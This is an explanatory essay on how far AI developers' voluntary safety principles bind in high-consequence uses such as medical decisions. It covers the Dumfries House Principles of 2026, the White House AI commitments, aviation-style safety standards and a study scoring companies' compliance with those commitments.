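# AI Developers' Safety Principles and How Far They Bind in High-Consequence Uses

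## What developers promise, and what can make a promise binding

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have published principles for its use since the late 2010s. Some of these documents are short lists of values. Others are usage policies, which set rules for a developer's customers and are usually part of the contract. Still others are frontier frameworks, which describe how a developer tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These documents repeatedly promise that people will stay in control of grave decisions, that the systems will be safe, and that they will not discriminate. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required the company to make.

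Such promises matter most in high-consequence uses, where an error can deprive someone of life, health, liberty or livelihood. Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department at night with a sudden headache. Software built on an AI model reads her brain scan, finds no bleeding and recommends that she go home. The doctor on duty has twenty other patients and agrees. If the software missed a bleed, she may die. The developer may have promised human control and safety. A doctor did approve the discharge, and the developer did test the software. Whether anyone could hold the company to either promise depends on what the promise meant and who had the right to enforce it.

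There is little dispute about which subjects safety principles should cover, but it is harder to settle how much their wording commits a company to. Public bodies chose much the same subjects as developers. For example, the European Commission's ethics guidelines, as listed in the *Appendix* of international principles compiled by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission, have headings for human oversight, technical robustness and safety, and non-discrimination.

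### What the three promises can mean

Human control can mean at least three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action, so hospital software could not discharge a patient until a doctor signed. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so the software would discharge patients and a doctor could stop any discharge. In the weakest arrangement, people take no part in the decision, but someone is answerable for it afterwards before a complaints board or a court.

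A company can call any of these human control or human responsibility. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, put it strongly in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), saying that developers must ensure "people are always in control". Press accounts differ on whether the Dumfries House Principles, which AI companies helped draft for King Charles III in December 2026, call for human responsibility or human control. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that humans keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences, while WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that humans must always control the technology.

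Even requiring a person's approval in advance can provide little control, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias). A doctor who has seen the software read three hundred scans correctly has some reason to approve the next result without checking it closely. A strong promise of control would therefore have to guarantee her enough time, access to the scan itself and freedom to disagree, as well as requiring her approval.

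A developer that promises safety may be making a weak promise about its conduct or a strong one about results. The weak promise is to test the system and reduce the risks the company finds, which the company can do even if patients are harmed. The strong promise is that, in a stated use, the system will cause a particular kind of harm no more often than a specified rate. Evidence of harm alone can disprove only the strong promise. "Safe by design" lies somewhere between the two, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

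A promise not to discriminate can mean only that the developer left race and sex out of the inputs. A stronger version concerns the error-rate gap, which is the difference in how often a system is wrong about one group and another. An average can hide this gap. Suppose 90% of patients belong to a majority group, and the software errs 0.5% of the time for them and 5.5% of the time for everyone else. Its overall error rate is only 1%, even though it errs eleven times as often for the minority.

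A promise of "no bias" is incomplete until the company names the error it means to equalise. When a disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect test cannot have the same detection rate, share of correct alarms and false-alarm rate in both. Suppose a disease affects 200 of every 1,000 people in one group and 100 of every 1,000 in another. A test catches 80% of the cases in both groups, and 80% of its alarms are correct in both. It then raises 40 false alarms among the 800 healthy people in the first group, or 5%, and 20 among the 900 healthy people in the second, or about 2.2%. This gap appears even if nobody tuned the test unfairly.

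### How a statement comes to bind

A promise is binding when someone other than the company that made it can enforce it. This can happen in several ways, which give the power of enforcement to quite different parties.

The simplest way to make a promise binding is to put it in a contract. A hospital that buys the scan-reading software can insist that the agreement include the developer's promise. If the developer breaks it, the hospital can withhold payment, cancel or sue. The patient is not a party to the contract and usually cannot sue on it. Developers' standard terms tend to bind the customer instead. A usage policy may require the hospital to keep a doctor in the decision, but the developer chooses whether to enforce that rule, and can waive it for a favoured buyer or rewrite it next year.

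Procurement terms are contract terms with a public buyer, which has more ways to bind a supplier than a private customer has. A government agency can require human approval or a maximum gap in error rates in its tender, reject bidders who fall short, audit the winner and bar a bad supplier from later work. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly bills the federal government for something that breaches a material term may also face a suit under the False Claims Act, brought by the Justice Department or by a whistleblower on the government's behalf. These measures affect only companies that want public business. They also depend on the agency wanting the safeguard, and it may want fewer limits than the developer has promised the public.

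Under consumer-protection law, a company that makes a false claim about its product to win customers commits a deceptive practice. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against the company, and in many states deceived customers can sue. But the claim has to be specific enough to be false. An investigator can check "A radiologist reviews every scan" against the records, but can't do the same with "We believe that people should remain in control." This has the awkward side effect that a company takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one, and the least by promising nothing.

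Under product liability, an injured person can sue the maker of a defective product, and sometimes the seller. She doesn't need a promise to sue, but a published one may help her show what safety a user could expect. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. American courts have not settled whether software is one. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A doctor's review of the software's output, even if the developer advertised it as protection for patients, can make causation harder to prove, because the developer will argue that the doctor's decision caused the harm.

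A legislature can also write a voluntary commitment into a statute, or require companies to publish a framework and follow it, as the EU AI Act and some US state laws do in different ways. A regulator or an attorney general then enforces the duty against every company the statute covers, including those that never promised anything. The effect depends on the penalties and on whether the enforcer has enough staff to find breaches.

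Technical enforcement does not require legal action. For example, the scan software could refuse to release a discharge order until the doctor has entered her own reading of the scan. Whoever controls the code, normally the developer, enforces such a rule against the user before harm occurs. But the developer can also delete the rule in the next update. Judged by who else can enforce it, a technical lock binds the developer only if a customer or regulator has the right to approve changes.

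Of these routes, only product liability and some state consumer laws are likely to give the woman with the headache, or her family, their own claim against the developer. The other routes depend on a hospital, an agency or a prosecutor acting for her.

### What a regulated safety standard contains

A regulated safety standard is a requirement, backed by a regulator's authority, that a maker must show with evidence that it meets before or while it sells a product. A complete standard names the hazards, sets a required level of safety for each, specifies the evidence needed, and leaves approval to someone independent of the maker. After the sale, it requires the maker to report incidents and allows the regulator to recall the product or stop its use.

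Large passenger aircraft offer the clearest example. The US regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its rule on aircraft systems, which it last revised through the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its consequences. Accompanying guidance in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines the classes and puts numbers to them:

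| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | No calculation required |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
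| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

In words, "extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. Engineers usually trace the number to accident records. Serious accidents once occurred about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that allowance among them, which gives each a limit of about one in a billion flight hours.

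Manufacturers are bound by the wording of the FAA rule. The one-in-a-billion figure is guidance, and they may propose other ways of showing that they comply. The FAA treats a favourable calculation as some evidence of compliance, but generally not enough on its own, because the assumptions behind it are uncertain. Whatever the calculated probability, no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

### Why testing alone cannot show one in a billion

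The obvious way to prove a failure rate is to run the system and count. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars, give the formula for the most favourable case, in which nothing goes wrong during the test. If R is the probability of getting through one hour without failure, the probability of n clean hours in a row is R to the power n. To claim R with confidence C, the tester needs

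n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For the aviation target, R is 1 − 0.000000001. At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3.0, and the denominator is about −0.000000001, which gives roughly 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years to complete them, and a thousand aircraft would need about 342 years. If the true failure rate were exactly one in a billion per hour, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of no failures in that many hours. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

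The problem is old. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli took a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculated how long testers would wait on average to see the first failure. The wait was over a million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000. They also examined the usual alternatives, including fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Applying their model to data from a real program, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed and that finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

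Redundancy improves reliability less when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli pointed to an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested the assumption of independence. In it, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and coincident errors were far more common than independence would allow, because programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases. A similar problem would probably arise where a developer uses one AI model to check another that it trained on much the same data.

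So certification also depends on evidence about the design. Engineers assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the aircraft would survive. They separate components so that the failure of one does not spread to others. For complex software, whose possible states are too many to list, the FAA accepts development assurance, in which the manufacturer defines the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The process is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more damage.

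Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepted that good practice is necessary for highly reliable software but found no evidence that it is sufficient. He reasoned that there was little data on how software from any given process performs in service, and that even good data would describe the average product rather than the one awaiting approval. Yet he granted that the service records of recent airliners had borne out the claims engineers made for them beforehand. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows how a numerical standard can limit a claim to what the evidence supports. Experts decided that the evidence for the software that shuts down the reactor did not support the planned claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. They settled for one in 1,000 after engineers re-examined the rest of the plant and found that this was enough.

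Under the aviation standard, when a manufacturer relies on the crew to catch a failure, the FAA also expects it to verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. If the crew cannot be expected to do so, the manufacturer must change the task or the system. Few promises to keep a human in the loop include a check like this.

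Regulators can also get safety approvals wrong, as the FAA did with Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's flight-control software could push the nose down based on a reading from one sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within seconds. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than several foreign authorities. In 2020 Congress told the agency to demand clearer documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times, and the FAA included that instruction in its 2024 guidance. Although the approval had failed, there was still a duty to investigate and a power to ground the fleet, and the grounding kept the aircraft out of American airline service until the end of 2020.

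Most AI developers' principles state no figure comparable to aviation's one in a billion, and they define no classes of hazard to which such a figure could apply. An aircraft system has a known function, but a general-purpose model may both draft letters and read medical scans, and a single failure rate for both tasks would be meaningless. This reason is weaker when someone sells the model for a particular use. Few such uses need a failure rate as low as aviation's, and testing can verify more ordinary targets. To show at 95% confidence that the scan software misses no more than one bleed in 1,000, a developer needs to test it on about 3,000 scans of patients who had a bleed, and the software must catch every one. To make the same claim for each of two groups of patients, the developer needs about 3,000 such scans from each group.

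Two of Littlewood's cautions would still apply. The test cases must resemble the cases in real use, since reliability in one hospital does not carry over to another with different patients and scanners. After any change to the software, a careful assessor starts counting again from zero, because the change may have introduced a new fault. A developer that updates its model every few months would have to repeat the test each time, or find some other argument that the old result still holds.

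Four questions apply when a developer's promise applies to a high-consequence use. What did the company promise, on the weakest and strongest fair readings of its words? Who outside the company can enforce the promise, and against whom? What evidence must the company produce, and who judges it? How did outcomes change, such as patient deaths, arrests of innocent people or the gap in error rates? The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because a company can keep its promise without changing outcomes, and harm can fall for unrelated reasons.

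## The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

The Dumfries House Principles are ten statements about how people should develop and use AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, published them on 4 December 2026 after talks with Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and others. They deal directly with killing, criminal conviction and access to medical care.

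### From Dumfries House to Buckingham Palace

The work began on 17 September 2026, when King Charles III brought about 60 people to Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. They came from civil society, government and the technology industry, according to *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026). They included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for developers to slow their work on the most advanced models, The National reports.

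The King asked the executives whether the world needed sufficient means of control before it was too late. Huang objected to a coordinated pause and argued that each company was responsible for deploying its own systems safely. Days later, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that if laboratories could not make their models safe, the answer was to shut them down.

Ditchley then ran confidential discussions with the participants and shaped the text. The King later said the debate had been robust, with some disagreement. Because the talks were private, outsiders cannot tell which company objected to which words, or whether an earlier draft was stricter. They also have no drafting record to help them interpret unclear wording, as courts sometimes do with statutes.

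The King launched the principles at a Buckingham Palace reception. Hassabis and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended, but Huang did not. According to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, the King said in his speech that the principles could never be the final word on such a fast-moving subject and that he hoped the people involved would put them into practice quickly.

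### What the principles cover

Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, describes a five-page document. In his account and other press reports, the principles cover these subjects:

- AI is an essential engine of human progress.
- Prudence at the frontier, where companies develop the most advanced systems, is common sense.
- AI must serve human beings and the environment.
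- Technical power gives nobody a right to govern, and no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI.
- Decisions to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty, must remain human.
- The principles apply to robots and self-driving cars as well as to software.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
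- AI should create good jobs and protect the entry-level roles in which young people start work.
- AI should widen access to education, especially for poorer young people.

The text also includes red lines on biological weapons, attacks on critical systems, and AI that replicates autonomously, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026). The drafters wanted governments to agree on these red lines internationally, and wanted those who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards to be held accountable.

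The principle on killing, conviction, care and liberty comes closest to a rule for high-consequence uses, so it matters most here that press accounts disagree on whether people must keep control or only responsibility. If people need only keep responsibility, as Eastern Eye reports, a hospital could arguably let software refuse treatment and name a doctor to answer complaints afterwards. In Freedom Bunker's version, people must make the decisions themselves, and a ceremonial sign-off does not count. That would rule out software that acts alone, and probably also systems with a human on the loop, because a doctor who merely fails to stop a refusal has not made the decision.

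The condition about ceremonial sign-offs is somewhat uncertain, because only Freedom Bunker reports it, in an article that appears to be a repost from elsewhere. If the report is accurate, the drafters recognized the problem of automation bias and tried to prevent it.

Even the stricter version covers only some high-consequence uses. It applies to denying care, but it is unclear whether that includes overlooking a need for care. If software misses a bleed and a doctor sends the patient home, the hospital can argue that it believed she needed no treatment and so did not deny her any, but her family would reasonably disagree. A similar dispute could arise over software that puts a patient at the bottom of a waiting list. None of the accounts mentions decisions to refuse someone a job, a loan or welfare payments, although a mistake in any of these can deprive a person of their livelihood.

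Eastern Eye reports that the principles call for rigorous testing before deployment and for investment in ways to detect, measure and reduce risks. The accounts mention no maximum failure rate and no independent body to judge the tests, so a developer could do both and still release scan-reading software that it knew missed one bleed in fifty. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, came closer to describing a regulated safety standard in his comments in the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). He wanted clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring as the system changes, and the means to intervene when something goes wrong. He presented this as work that engineers still have to do.

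"Honest by design" could mean that the software shows a doctor how uncertain its recommendation is. It could also mean that the developer does not exaggerate what the software can do, which consumer-protection and advertising laws often already require.

The principles do not seem to treat bias as a separate subject. Neither Ditchley's summary nor the press accounts mention discrimination or differences in error rates between groups. The fairness principle is about how benefits and burdens are shared, and Faisal reports that the burdens include AI's use of energy, water and land. Someone could stretch the principle to cover medical errors by arguing that a group whose illnesses the software misses more often carries an unfair share of the burden. But a company could just as easily cite cheaper scans for everyone as a fairly shared benefit.

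The National quotes what may be the developers' most substantial concession: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, that puts a system to use. Unlike many developers' standard terms, this sentence leaves part of the responsibility with the developer.

But the sentence gives no way to measure proportion. If a wrong refusal causes £1 million of harm, a hospital might think the developer should pay 70% because it designed the software, while the developer might offer 10% because the hospital set the doctor's workload. Both could call their figure proportionate. "Foreseeable" is also ambiguous. If it covers only what a developer actually foresaw, the developer can reduce its responsibility by testing less. English negligence law avoids this because its test is what a reasonable person in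 the developer's position would have foreseen. If a company changed its contracts so that it had to pay part of the damages when its software contributes to an injury, that would be a practical sign that it accepted the principle.

### What the companies did

The reports agree that the companies took part in the discussions and sent people to the reception. They differ over whether the companies also agreed to the principles or signed them.

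The word "signatories" is probably a loose description of companies that expressed agreement with the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, writes that developers signed on, and cites the BBC for a list of signatories. But Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*, a Romanian summary of BBC reporting, reports that the companies agreed to the principles and doesn't mention signatures. Freedom Bunker, also citing the BBC, reports an agreement but states that no company formally signed. Faisal found no list of signatories in the document, and the Ditchley Foundation's announcement calls the companies participants and contributors.

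Freedom Bunker reports that royal sources told the Press Association the companies had shown voluntary support by helping to draft the principles and attending the launch. George Osborne went a little further by welcoming the principles on behalf of OpenAI, but welcoming them is weaker than promising to follow them. On this evidence, it is doubtful whether the principles count even as a voluntary commitment by each company.

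That distinction can matter under European Union consumer law. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business may be misleading consumers if it breaks a code of conduct that it has undertaken to follow. The business must have told consumers that it was bound by the code, and the commitment must be firm and verifiable. Attending a reception would not count as an undertaking, and most of the ten principles are too general to be firm and verifiable commitments. The directive also protects only consumers, so a hospital could not rely on it.

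The principles have no enforcement mechanism and require no reports from the companies, and the accounts mention no audits. By comparison, the US administration has set deadlines for some of the promises in the White House accord of September 2026, although LaCasse found no stated consequence for missing them.

### A refusal approved in six seconds

Suppose a hospital in England uses software to recommend which patients should receive a new heart valve. The software estimates that a 78-year-old man would gain too little from the operation and recommends refusing him. The cardiologist has 40 recommendations to get through before her clinic opens, and she approves this one six seconds after it appears. At that speed she will finish the list in four minutes, whereas spending fifteen minutes on each patient's record would take her ten hours.

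The hospital has complied with the principle on its weakest reading, because a qualified person approved the refusal and is responsible for it. The strongest reading required her to consider the man's case herself, with a real chance of reaching a different answer.

The six seconds alone don't prove that she failed to do this. She may have examined him the previous week and already decided that the operation was too dangerous, in which case the software only confirmed her view. Or she may have read only the software's recommendation. An investigator would want to know whether she opened his record and whether she wrote down her own opinion before she saw the recommendation.

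The hospital's overall figures would also help. Suppose independent specialists re-examine a sample of cases and estimate that 5% of the software's refusals are wrong, or about 50 in every 1,000. If the hospital's doctors had reversed only three of 1,000 refusals, they would have approved at least about 47 mistakes, which would be good evidence that their reviews were largely a formality. However, the press accounts of the principles do not define a real human decision, so the hospital and the patient could still disagree about how many mistakes a genuine reviewer should catch. Existing experiments on human review could help a regulator choose a threshold.

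Anyone could accuse the hospital of breaking the principle, but the principle gives no one a duty to investigate. The patient may not know that the hospital used software. The hospital holds the records of how long each review took and has an obvious reason not to publish them. The developer may never see those records, and if it does, it risks losing a customer by complaining.

The patient has better options under existing law. Under UK data-protection law, as amended in 2025, a significant decision counts as automated when no person was meaningfully involved in it. The patient can then contest the decision and ask for human intervention, and the Information Commissioner can investigate. This test is close to the one about ceremonial sign-offs, but an outsider can apply it. The duty falls mainly on the hospital because it made the decision.

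He might also sue for negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, has published a legal statement on harm from AI. The statement does not bind courts, but it is a useful guide to how they may reason. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* explains that a professional may be negligent if she fails to check an AI system's output effectively, and that her employer can be liable for her mistake. She could also be negligent for failing to use AI.

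To win damages, the man would generally have to show that a careful review would have prevented the harm. If a careful cardiologist would also have refused the operation, the man would probably receive no damages. The hospital would still have broken the strong version of the Dumfries House principle, because no one really decided his case. Unlike negligence law, the principle protects a patient's interest in having a person consider him even when the answer would be the same.

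A claim against the developer would be harder. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of liability between developers and their customers, and negligence law to apply where there is no contract. Mondaq's *AI Liability* reports the taskforce's view that developers could be liable where they have created a "source of danger", though the result would depend heavily on the facts. Strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove fault, currently applies in England only where the AI is part of a physical product. It would not cover software that sends recommendations to a doctor's screen. The developer could therefore share responsibility in the sense the principles describe without paying the patient any compensation.

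### The case for the text, and Britain's G20 plan

The Ditchley Foundation intended the principles to state values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to serve as a system of regulation. Hassabis praised them for the same reason. Khaleej Times reports that he told guests the principles look beyond regulation to the values people want to live by. On this view, it would be unfair to fault the text for lacking penalties.

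Companies that compete fiercely helped to write the Dumfries House Principles, under which some decisions must remain human and developers share responsibility for harm. A journalist can now ask any of these companies how its hospital products meet that standard. More usefully, a hospital could copy the words into a tender, define a real human decision by the information and time a doctor must have, and require the developer to design its software accordingly. The company would be embarrassed to object to a principle it had helped to draft. The contract would then bind the company to the principle.

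The main argument against the text is that supporting it requires so little of a company. Reports of the launch mention no product that a company would withdraw or contract that it would change. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but said that companies could no longer act as though they decided what happens. In comments reported by Antena 3, he called on governments to listen to the developers' own warnings and mocked officials who had responded to AI incidents by offering developers tax breaks and sites for data centres.

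Voluntary principles can also give politicians an excuse to delay legislation, though there is little sign of that here so far. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published proposals for regulation shortly before the launch, and Burnham was already seeking an international agreement. In January 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted to use the year to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify at their Manchester summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV.

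The principles could help Burnham by showing that leading American developers accept human control in principle. The red lines are probably the most useful part for diplomats, because a biological weapon or a self-replicating system could harm people far from where it was built. Agreement would still be difficult because the G20 works by consensus. Its leaders' declarations are political statements that do not become law by themselves, and governments have not said they will use the Dumfries House text as a draft. Even a successful summit would help the man with the failing heart valve only if Parliament or the health service then specified what a doctor must do before approving a refusal.

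## The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026

It is unclear whether any company promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles, but many of the same companies have made written promises to the White House. In July 2023, under President Joe Biden, seven AI developers agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust, and nine more companies joined them over the following year. In September 2026, under President Donald Trump, six developers signed a shorter accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Neither document is legally binding. Outsiders know more about how companies acted on the 2023 commitments, because Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

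### Eight commitments and a narrow scope

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to make the commitments (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

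*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House's full text, lists two commitments under safety. Companies promised to red-team their models, by having people attack them to find out how they can fail or do harm, and to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and governments. Under security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The remaining four concern trust. Companies promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on social risks such as discrimination, and use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

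Many of these promises covered very few models. Wherever a commitment mentioned particular models, the July text limited it to generative models (those that produce text, images or sound) "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models already at that frontier. The promise to red-team new models therefore did not apply to any model that was publicly available on the day of the announcement.

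The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If it referred to the frontier as of July 2023, the commitments would cover most new flagship models within a few years. If it referred to the frontier at the time of each release, they would cover only a model stronger than everything already on sale. A company that released the world's second-best model would then have no commitment to red-team it, even if it was nearly as dangerous as the best.

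The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version for the second group of companies, compared each new model with the same company's most advanced one, so it also covered developers behind the frontier. But it left out any smaller or cheaper model that a company released alongside its best, and customers may well choose the cheaper one for routine work in a hospital or a benefits office. The September text also added qualifications. Companies would give attention to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would red-team in ways consistent with their contracts.

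### What the companies promised on safety, bias and human control

The introduction to the 2023 text states that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public. The commitments themselves are weaker because they cover conduct and not outcomes. A company must test its models, with help from independent experts, and publish the results where it can responsibly do so. The text sets no acceptable failure rate, gives no one outside the company the power to approve a release, and doesn't require a company to delay a model that does badly in its tests.

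Companies must give bias significant attention in red-teaming, discuss it in their public reports, and prioritise research on avoiding it. But the text doesn't specify which kind of error to equalise across groups, or require separate results by sex or ethnicity. The developer of the brain-scan software could therefore discuss the general risk of unfair models without reporting how often its own product misses a bleed in each group.

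The commitments do not address human control of decisions. The closest passages have red-teamers examine whether a model can control physical systems or copy itself, which concerns people's control over the model and has little to do with whether a doctor decides a patient's treatment. The reports on appropriate and inappropriate uses might help indirectly. Wang and colleagues note, for instance, that Amazon states in its documentation that its Nova models are not designed to give medical, legal or financial advice. But a hospital that used Nova for diagnosis would not break the White House commitments, because hospitals were not party to them.

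The Biden White House called the commitments only a first step and wrote that managing the risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The next administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, and added criteria for what would count as evidence. For 16 companies, that meant 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. A company scored zero on an indicator if they found no adequate public evidence for it.

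The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but it is a little less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each gave points at random to about half the cases would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. That seems right, since reasonable people will differ on what it takes to "advance privacy".

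The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
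| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for outside reports of weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92% score for marking AI-generated content is high partly because half of the companies made no model that generates sound or images, and the researchers gave each of them the full four points by default. They also gave Palantir three points for weight security by default because they did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Removing these 35 points, and the corresponding questions for those companies, lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

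Palantir is also the reason for the two figures on weight security. The study's headline figure of 17% counts Palantir as zero, while the detailed results give it full marks and arrive at 23%. Either way, the score is the lowest of the eight. This doesn't prove that the companies guarded their weights badly, since they have good reason to keep security details from potential thieves. But each of the three points went to at least one real developer, so a company can disclose something about its security without revealing exactly how it works.

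Seven companies showed that their own staff red-teamed models in the required areas. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every risk on the White House's list. Google did not show this because its published tests left out what happens when a model uses tools and interacts with other systems.

### How the commitment on bias earned its points

The title of the seventh commitment refers to research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", and in the paragraph below it, companies recognise that avoiding bias is important. But they commit only to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues made one indicator from each of these four activities, and none covers whether a company studied, measured or reduced bias.

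Adobe got one point out of four, for blocking known images of child sexual abuse. It got no point for its published research on fairness in AI, although that is the subject of the title, because the scorers did not count fairness research as safety research. Google got all four points, but its score of 100% does not show whether its models make more mistakes about one group of people than another.

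The commitment's drafting is mostly to blame. The researchers could have made a fifth indicator from the title, but it would have measured only whether a company did some research.

Two indicators under other commitments mention bias. One requires red-teaming to cover it along with the other listed risks, and the other asks whether the company reports on societal risks "such as fairness and bias". Cohere earned the point for the second with results from a public test for toxic and biased text, and Anthropic with tests for discrimination and stereotypes. OpenAI earned the same point by assessing whether its model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and how it would affect different occupations. Neither assessment concerns whether the model treats people equally, though both address societal risks.

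Even under a stricter reading of this indicator, the score would not depend on the results. A developer would get the point for publishing error rates eleven times as high for one group of patients as for another, but would get nothing for software that was equally accurate for both groups if it did not publish the figures.

### Disclosure, harm and the missing baseline

The whole study is limited because its scores measure what companies disclosed. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, and point out that only the sixth commitment required public reports. Salesforce, for example, had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

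Points could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also sometimes disagreed with the accounts that some companies published of how they had kept the commitments. Meta, for instance, counted its public model documentation as information sharing, while the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public.

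None of the 30 indicators counts thefts of model weights, injuries caused by a model, or any other harm. A company could raise its score from 50% to 80% by publishing existing internal documents, without making its products any safer. Publishing them might still be useful, since customers and regulators could read them. But readers cannot conclude from the scores that a company with 80% is safer than one with 50%, let alone how much safer.

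The study also doesn't estimate what the companies would have done without the commitments. Some of the work that earned points predated them. Salesforce got its point for protecting children on the basis of a 2019 document, published four years before it joined. OpenAI had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which companies selling a product have a commercial reason to do anyway.

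Differences between companies cannot fill this gap. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on the safety of advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, which explains up to 7 percentage points of the difference. Much of the rest may be because the members are large companies with staff to write safety documents.

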